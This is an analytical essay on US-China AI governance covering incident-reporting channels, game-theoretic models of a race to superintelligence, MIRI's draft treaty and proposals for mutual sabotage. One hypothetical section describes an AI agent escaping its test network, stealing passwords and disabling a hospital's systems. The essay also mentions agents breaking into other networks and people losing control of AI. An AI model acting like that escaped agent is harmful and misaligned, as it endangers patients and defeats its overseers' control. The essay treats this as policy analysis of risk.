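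The exchange promised for November took place if the leaders' own meeting on 19 November counts, which is what the Korea Times had understood the White House to mean. There is no public record of the kind of round Bessent described, in which specialists would compare how they test models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA beforehand that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country saw the risks. The leaders may have done that in Shenzhen, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

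### What a working channel needs

The governments connected by the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow knew where their own missiles were, but an AI incident would usually begin inside a company, and the government might not know about it. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents.

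Such rules exist only in part, and the United States has no general federal duty to report such incidents. Since January 2026 a California law has required the biggest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. But these laws are aimed at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so they probably would not cover a breach like the one at Medicare, and the reports do not automatically reach Washington. Since November 2025 China has required organisations to report serious cyber incidents on their own networks within hours. That would alert Beijing to an attack on a Chinese hospital, but it is less clear that the rule would make a Chinese laboratory report an attack by its agent on someone else's network.

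The two governments also need a threshold for issuing warnings. If it is too low, important warnings will be lost among reports of agents visiting the wrong website, and if it is too high, warnings will come after the damage. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says anything involving the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Bessent's standard of a "national security event" has no published definition.

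The channel also needs someone on duty who understands the messages. OpenAI's warning to Australia went to an inbox for tip-offs, where it waited. Triolo suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety bodies, or new regulators, could run the channel. The US Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models, and China formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2025, but neither government has publicly assigned anyone to run the channel.

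Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A warning about an agent reveals something about what the agent can do and how its makers lost control of it. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue talks with China are worthwhile partly because Washington learns about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This also gives Beijing a good reason to say little. The governments have published no list of what every warning should contain, but they could agree in advance on a few facts, such as times, network addresses and affected systems, and leave out how the model works.

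Finally, the two governments need rules for what happens after a warning, starting with an obligation to answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and Beijing declined. In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime and promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise. For AI, the two governments have not said how fast a reply must come, who investigates, or whether a warning counts as an admission of fault.

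### A runaway agent in a hospital

Chan's example of an incident is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is training an agent on a badly configured test network to find weaknesses in software. At 9 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, the agent escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it is 1 p.m. on Saturday. It collects passwords and restarts servers. The hospital loses its patient records and has to turn ambulances away.

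The hospital reports the attack to the Chinese authorities, as the law requires. The authorities trace the traffic to rented servers in a third country, but cannot tell whether criminals or American intelligence sent it, or whether it was a mistake.

In the best case, an engineer at the company notices within an hour and stops the agent. California's law gives the company 24 hours to tell an authority that lives are in danger, but no rule specifies which office in Washington it should notify. Even if it calls the right one, it is past midnight there by then, and an official has to decide whether an incident at one hospital is a national security event, then find someone in Beijing who will answer the phone.

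A useful warning would explain that the agent belonged to an American company and that nobody had meant it to leave the test network. It would also include when the agent stopped, which addresses it had used and which passwords it had taken, so that the hospital could change those passwords and look for anything the agent had left behind. Beijing might want proof that it was an accident. The best proof is the company's logs, but the company would regard them as trade secrets, and they could show Chinese engineers how a leading American agent attacks a network. An extract would reveal less, but Beijing would have to trust that nobody had edited it.

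It would be worse if the company had noticed nothing, as happened at first with the Medicare breach. Beijing would then call first, and American officials would have to ask every large laboratory whether the agent was theirs, with no quick way to compel an answer over a weekend. A confident denial that proved false days later would do more harm than silence. The rules should therefore let a government say that it does not know yet, and require it to say when it will call again.

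If the hospital had not noticed either, because the agent only copied files, Washington could keep quiet and probably not be found out. Beijing would be tempted to do the same if a Chinese agent got into an Ohio hospital. Chinese officials could force a laboratory to answer questions sooner than American officials could, but Washington would have more trouble believing what the Chinese officials passed on.

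### What rivalry did for the talks, and to them

Rivalry gave the two governments a reason to want this channel. When an American agent broke into an Australian website, Australia complained and asked for an explanation. China already expects American cyberattacks, so after a similar break-in it might retaliate before getting an explanation. Bessent said in September that moving from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, and an ally would hardly have needed the same reassurance. Trump also faced pressure at home. KJZZ links his guardrails to a growing number of technology failures in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

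Having only two parties probably helped as well. Trump and Xi went from a plan to talk in May to an agreement on a channel in September, without 191 other governments to satisfy. The number of parties does not explain everything, since dozens of countries agreed about as fast on the nuclear accident warning treaty that followed Chernobyl. Trump and Xi had no accident to hurry them, but their September text lacks the treaty's detail on what a government must report.

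Both leaders can also act without anyone else's approval. Trump moved from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to joint guardrails in about eight weeks without involving Congress, and he could move back just as quickly.

Neither government will accept anything that slows it down. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Beijing speaks more warmly of safety, but it has not offered to hold back its own companies. In July it signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, after which Chinese state media claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Both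 governments can still accept an incident channel because reporting an accident need not slow anyone's research. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, believes China is close enough behind to think it can catch up. He suspects that September's limited results were already near the limit of what the relationship allows.

Suspicion of spying does more direct damage. Intellectual property protection was already on the American agenda for September, and the spying scandal at Nvidia followed in November. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations a smear, and Bessent says nobody raised them in Shenzhen. But a channel for AI incidents requires each side to believe the other's account of a break-in. An American official who thinks Chinese laboratories steal American models will wonder whether a reported accident was really a theft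 that somebody had detected, and Chinese officials have similar grounds for doubt.

The November rule on rented chips came out three days before Trump met Xi and took effect the day they met. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's department had helped write the rule while he was running the dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

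Xi nevertheless went to the airport to greet Trump, which Chinese leaders almost never do. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says this is because Beijing needs to stop a spiral of new controls and sees Trump as its best chance. If she is right, the chip rule made Xi friendlier to Trump without giving Xi any more reason to be open about AI accidents.

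Chinese experts expect competition to continue. Cui Fan, who teaches at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, which is close to what Bessent himself says. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the summit would not change the American choice to compete and warned against "excessive illusions". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He noted that Trump's approach to China had not changed after his party's midterm losses, and wanted officials on both sides to carry out what the leaders had agreed.

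Keeping chips out of the September talks made an agreement possible, and Beijing has so far not tied the channel to them. But China has suspended contacts with the United States over other disputes. In August 2022 it cut off several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to the island. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise. But given this record, China might well close it in protest when a mistaken attack would be most dangerous. The leaders could add a rule that neither side will suspend the channel during a dispute. Beijing could easily break that promise, but it would have to do so publicly.

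Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Import duties and the future of the trade truce are on the agenda, and neither government has announced anything on AI. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after a new Congress convenes, and Democrats in that Congress want stricter controls on chips. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He leaves office in January 2029, and no treaty would bind his successor to keep the channel.

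## Draft treaties on superintelligence and the logic of a race

The incident channel does not require Washington or Beijing to slow down. Some proposals would have both stop before they reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed. A common reply is that no state can safely stop while its rival continues. Whether that is true depends on what each state would gain and risk by racing.

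### An illustrative race

Suppose that two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. The numbers are illustrative and represent how much each government values an outcome. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of 10 or −5, an average of 2.5. If at least one state races, there is also a probability p of a disaster, in which case both get −100 instead.

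If the rival holds back, a state that also holds back gets 4. A state that races gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, for an expected payoff of 10 − 110p. Racing therefore pays more than holding back only if p is below 6/110, or about 5.5 per cent.

If the rival races, disaster is equally likely whatever the state does, so only the other payoffs matter. Racing gives 2.5 on average and holding back gives −5. Racing is therefore always the best reply to a rival that races, even if the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

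| Chance of disaster | Race, rival holds back | Hold back, rival holds back | Race, rival races | Hold back, rival races | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 4 | 0.45 | −6.9 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | −1 | 4 | −7.75 | −14.5 | 57% |
| 20% | −12 | 4 | −18 | −24 | 27% |

When the risk is below 5.5 per cent, both states race although both would do better if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Verification alone would not help, because a government that knew its rival had stopped would race anyway. An agreement would also need a penalty for racing, which would have to exceed 3.8 at a 2 per cent risk.

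When the risk from racing is above 5.5 per cent, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't. The outcome depends on trust, some of which verification can provide. The more dangerous the race, the less trust a government needs to hold back. At a risk of 6 per cent it must be 92 per cent sure that its rival will do the same, but at 20 per cent it need only be a little over 25 per cent sure.

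However, both governments must believe the danger is above this threshold. If Beijing estimates it at 20 per cent and Washington at 2 per cent, Washington will race, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot verify how dangerous a government believes superintelligence to be.

### What a fuller model changes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a paper not yet peer-reviewed, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, a leading state and a following state each choose once whether to race or pause. The model assumes a 15 per cent chance that people lose control of the superintelligence if a racing state wins, and no such chance if a state that paused wins. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale.

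Four other quantities can vary:

- how far ahead the leader is;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- how uncertain it is what building superintelligence requires, since more uncertainty makes the result less dependent on who is ahead;
- the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1.

In this model, unlike in the illustrative race, a state that holds back against a racer can still win. If the two states are equally strong, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale), racing against a state that has paused raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The pausing state wins the other 18 per cent of the time, and does so safely, so pausing cuts the risk of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12. If the disaster is bad enough, that reduction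 is worth a smaller chance of winning.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for two such states. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they either both pause or both race, depending on trust. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

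A large lead produces a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and losing control is three times as bad as winning is good. The leader should then pause regardless of what the follower does, but the follower should race, because cutting corners is its only realistic way to win. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It counts against the view that a large American lead would make it safe for America to pause.

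They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which moves the world towards a pause. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is poor evidence of a lasting trend. Progress in AI may also have the opposite effect. It makes people more afraid of losing control but also surer that superintelligence is possible, and in the model that confidence encourages racing.

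In the model, a pause also ends well, because both states then compete for a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. The pause in effect only gives them time to solve the safety problem. The most developed draft treaty, by contrast, provides for a pause lasting decades.

### A treaty to stop at today's models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. In a May blog post, MIRI (2026) repeated its view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. People who hold that view put the danger far above 5.5 per cent, so the draft concentrates on giving each side enough assurance to stop.

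Any state could join, but the Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. A separate technical body would keep the registers, propose changes to the rules and coordinate inspections, and either Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency its director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft gives these two countries the lead because they have most of the top developers. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

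The limits depend on how many calculations go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data.
- Below 10²², anyone could train without asking.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ would be illegal.

The ceiling on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model needs extra safety duties, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model of late 2024. Nobody could train a new general model on V3's scale, though people could keep using the old ones. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it, but nobody knows what a model can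 do until after training.

### Counting chips and watching researchers

To enforce the limits on training, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to bring every group of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared sites open to inspection. The November rule on rented chips starts at 750 H200s, which are as fast as H100s by the measure in American export rules. The draft's threshold is much lower because of how much computing 16 chips can do. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, they make about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, enough to reach 10²² in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

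Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would easily find the largest sites from their size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. The draft describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and difficult below 100. To find the smaller sites, a government would have to rely on another government's police to search sales records honestly. New chips would be easier to track, because the supply chain has few factories to watch.

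Inspectors would then have to determine what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the jobs an owner had declared to see whether the results matched. Training also requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let finished models run. If inspectors still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Controls built into the chips might replace most of these visits, but the draft puts reliable versions two to five years away.

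Restricting chips is not enough, because training methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. A single advance can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

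The draft treaty bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place American and Chinese auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to watch. But a small group with ordinary computers might pursue an entirely different method, which would be hard to detect, according to the draft.

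Governments could abuse the power to monitor scientists' careers. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that, on the current path, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. That argument holds only if superintelligence is close. If it is many decades away or impossible, the monitoring would restrict freedom for little benefit.

The draft lets old models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That reason is already somewhat weaker because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues note. Once models can do much of the research, the draft says, governments will have to control their use as well as their training, and use is much harder to verify.

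### Vetoes, outsiders and force

A member that suspected cheating could request a short-notice inspection, and the accused country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the MIRI draft keeps a veto for its two leading members, which makes the treaty easier for them to sign but harder to enforce against them.

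The draft relies on spying to make up for this. Each member would use its satellites and intelligence services to check the others, and would promise not to interfere when they checked it. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which the nuclear inspection system does not require. A researcher who thought a secret project might kill everyone would have a strong reason to report it.

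Members would not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. As in the ozone treaty, this would give those countries a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would usually begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could hack the project to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The draft describes such action as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would disagree, since a training run is not an armed attack.

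A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. These terms are much stricter than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left while keeping its plutonium.

Almost everything in the draft depends on states. The technical body would have no police or spies of its own, and the draft says that giving it an adequate intelligence service would be unprecedented. National governments would search for chips, punish researchers and, if necessary, carry out bombing. The United States would use its existing power to take private property for public purposes in return for payment. Congress has restricted private research before, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it.

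Other countries would have very little say, because the two Council members could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Denmark, by contrast, can vote on the EU laws that bind it. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and suggest smaller steps first, including AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials and sharing the locations of large data centres.

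### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed that states use the threat of force, without a treaty, to deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. A state that sought sole control would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by hacking and in the extreme by attacking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already more or less in this position, since data centres are large and vulnerable. They wanted governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to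 build data centres away from cities.

The proposal would change the payoffs in the illustrative race. At a 2 per cent risk of disaster, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 7.8, compared with 4 for a state that holds back. If sabotage left the racer with nothing, it would need to succeed only about half the time to remove the advantage of racing. Governments could then hold back without trusting each other or believing that superintelligence was especially dangerous.

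However, sabotage would have to be fairly reliable, and attackers would need to know when to use it. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI may look from outside like ordinary work in a data centre. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. They do not rule out such a war, because in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining an advantage. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI systems were plainly improving themselves at great speed, so the threat would be most credible when little time was left to carry it out.

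David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, wrote an essay on what the proposal would need to deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Threatened governments might hide or bury their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Training runs also often fail, and a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival for an ordinary fault.

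The MIRI draft includes the same threat but tries to limit it. A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the Council could punish an unjustified attack. But if the attacker was the United States or China, it could veto the punishment.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build and keep a large lead in AI. That lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous point and give up some of its advantage for safety, which a government in a close race could not risk. Washington could then set up an international safety system and persuade others to accept it. He feared that if an authoritarian state won the race, superintelligence could keep it in power permanently.

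The illustrative race is unfair to Aschenbrenner's argument because it fixes the chance of disaster, while he expects that a leader with time to spare would reduce it. He also has a good answer to calls for America to stop alone. If China will race whatever America does, stopping gives up the prize without removing the danger. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which made this point by citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, a plan worth more than $53 billion.

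Rendall and colleagues find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States.

Their paper identifies three risks of a race. The United States could lose it, it could lead to war, and, worst in their view, people could lose control of AI. War could result because governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the dead hand, that could have launched its missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. Fear of falling behind could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

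They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces most talk of a Chinese race to Americans, many of them in the technology industry. The US government's willingness to sell China H200 chips suggests that it does not always act as if it were racing either. Racing is always the best reply to a racer, so a false belief that China is racing could start a real race. But from outside, a government that wanted to race quietly would look much the same as one that was not racing.

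The draft treaties' most practical proposal is for countries to share research on keeping AI under control, even with rivals, since no government wants a rival's superintelligence to escape. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The illustrative race suggests that sharing better safety research could leave both states worse off. If the research cut the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 per cent, two states that had trusted each other enough to hold back would start to race, and each would expect about −2.6 instead of 4. Sharing the research is still worthwhile if they were going to race anyway, because it raises the expected result of a race from −7.75 to −2.6.

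### Agreements kept on the shelf

Governments are not ready to sign anything like the MIRI draft, so some researchers want them to prepare texts now for use after a crisis. Chatham House calls these "off-the-shelf" agreements. Its main example is the early American draft of the ozone treaty's Kigali amendment.

Chatham House says such an agreement needs three things. Governments must agree in advance on its scope and purpose, the main duties, the wording and, in general terms, how to deal with violations. The agreement must come in parts that governments can choose from and adapt, because nobody knows whether the crisis will involve a biological weapon, a military system or a failing bank. And it should use bodies that can already enforce rules, since institutions built from scratch after a crisis usually fail, according to Wilkinson and colleagues.

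They also propose "red lines", levels of danger that governments define in advance. Crossing one would set off an agreed procedure, such as a duty to warn other countries if someone used AI to design a biological weapon. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, made a related proposal in January 2026. Governments would agree on a threshold that marks the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, and hold an international convention to decide how to govern it. Governments could act on such a red line before a disaster, though they could still argue over whether anyone had crossed it.

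The MIRI draft meets these conditions only in part. Its text is detailed, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to divide it into several agreements and introduce it in stages. Existing intelligence, customs and export control agencies would do much of the enforcement. But the technical body would be new, and no government has agreed to any of the wording. The Kigali draft, by contrast, came from a government that wanted it adopted, and it amended a treaty that every UN member had already joined.

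In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that preparation is worth much of the effort now going into it. He argues that the AI summits and the G7 have not produced working institutions, and that a sudden "wake-up call" becomes less likely as politicians get used to rapid progress. The response to the 2026 break-ins is some evidence against him, since Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But the channel requires far less than any of these drafts.

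Chatham House's own advice has a more serious weakness. It suggests leaving the hard questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the agreement and bring it into force. This makes drafting easier, but similar questions defeated the 1946 plan and are still holding up the pandemic treaty. Verification would take longer to prepare than any other part of an AI agreement, because most of the equipment and trained inspectors do not exist yet. Governments could start on it now without promising to limit anything, for example by letting each other's inspectors practise on a data centre that does no secret work.
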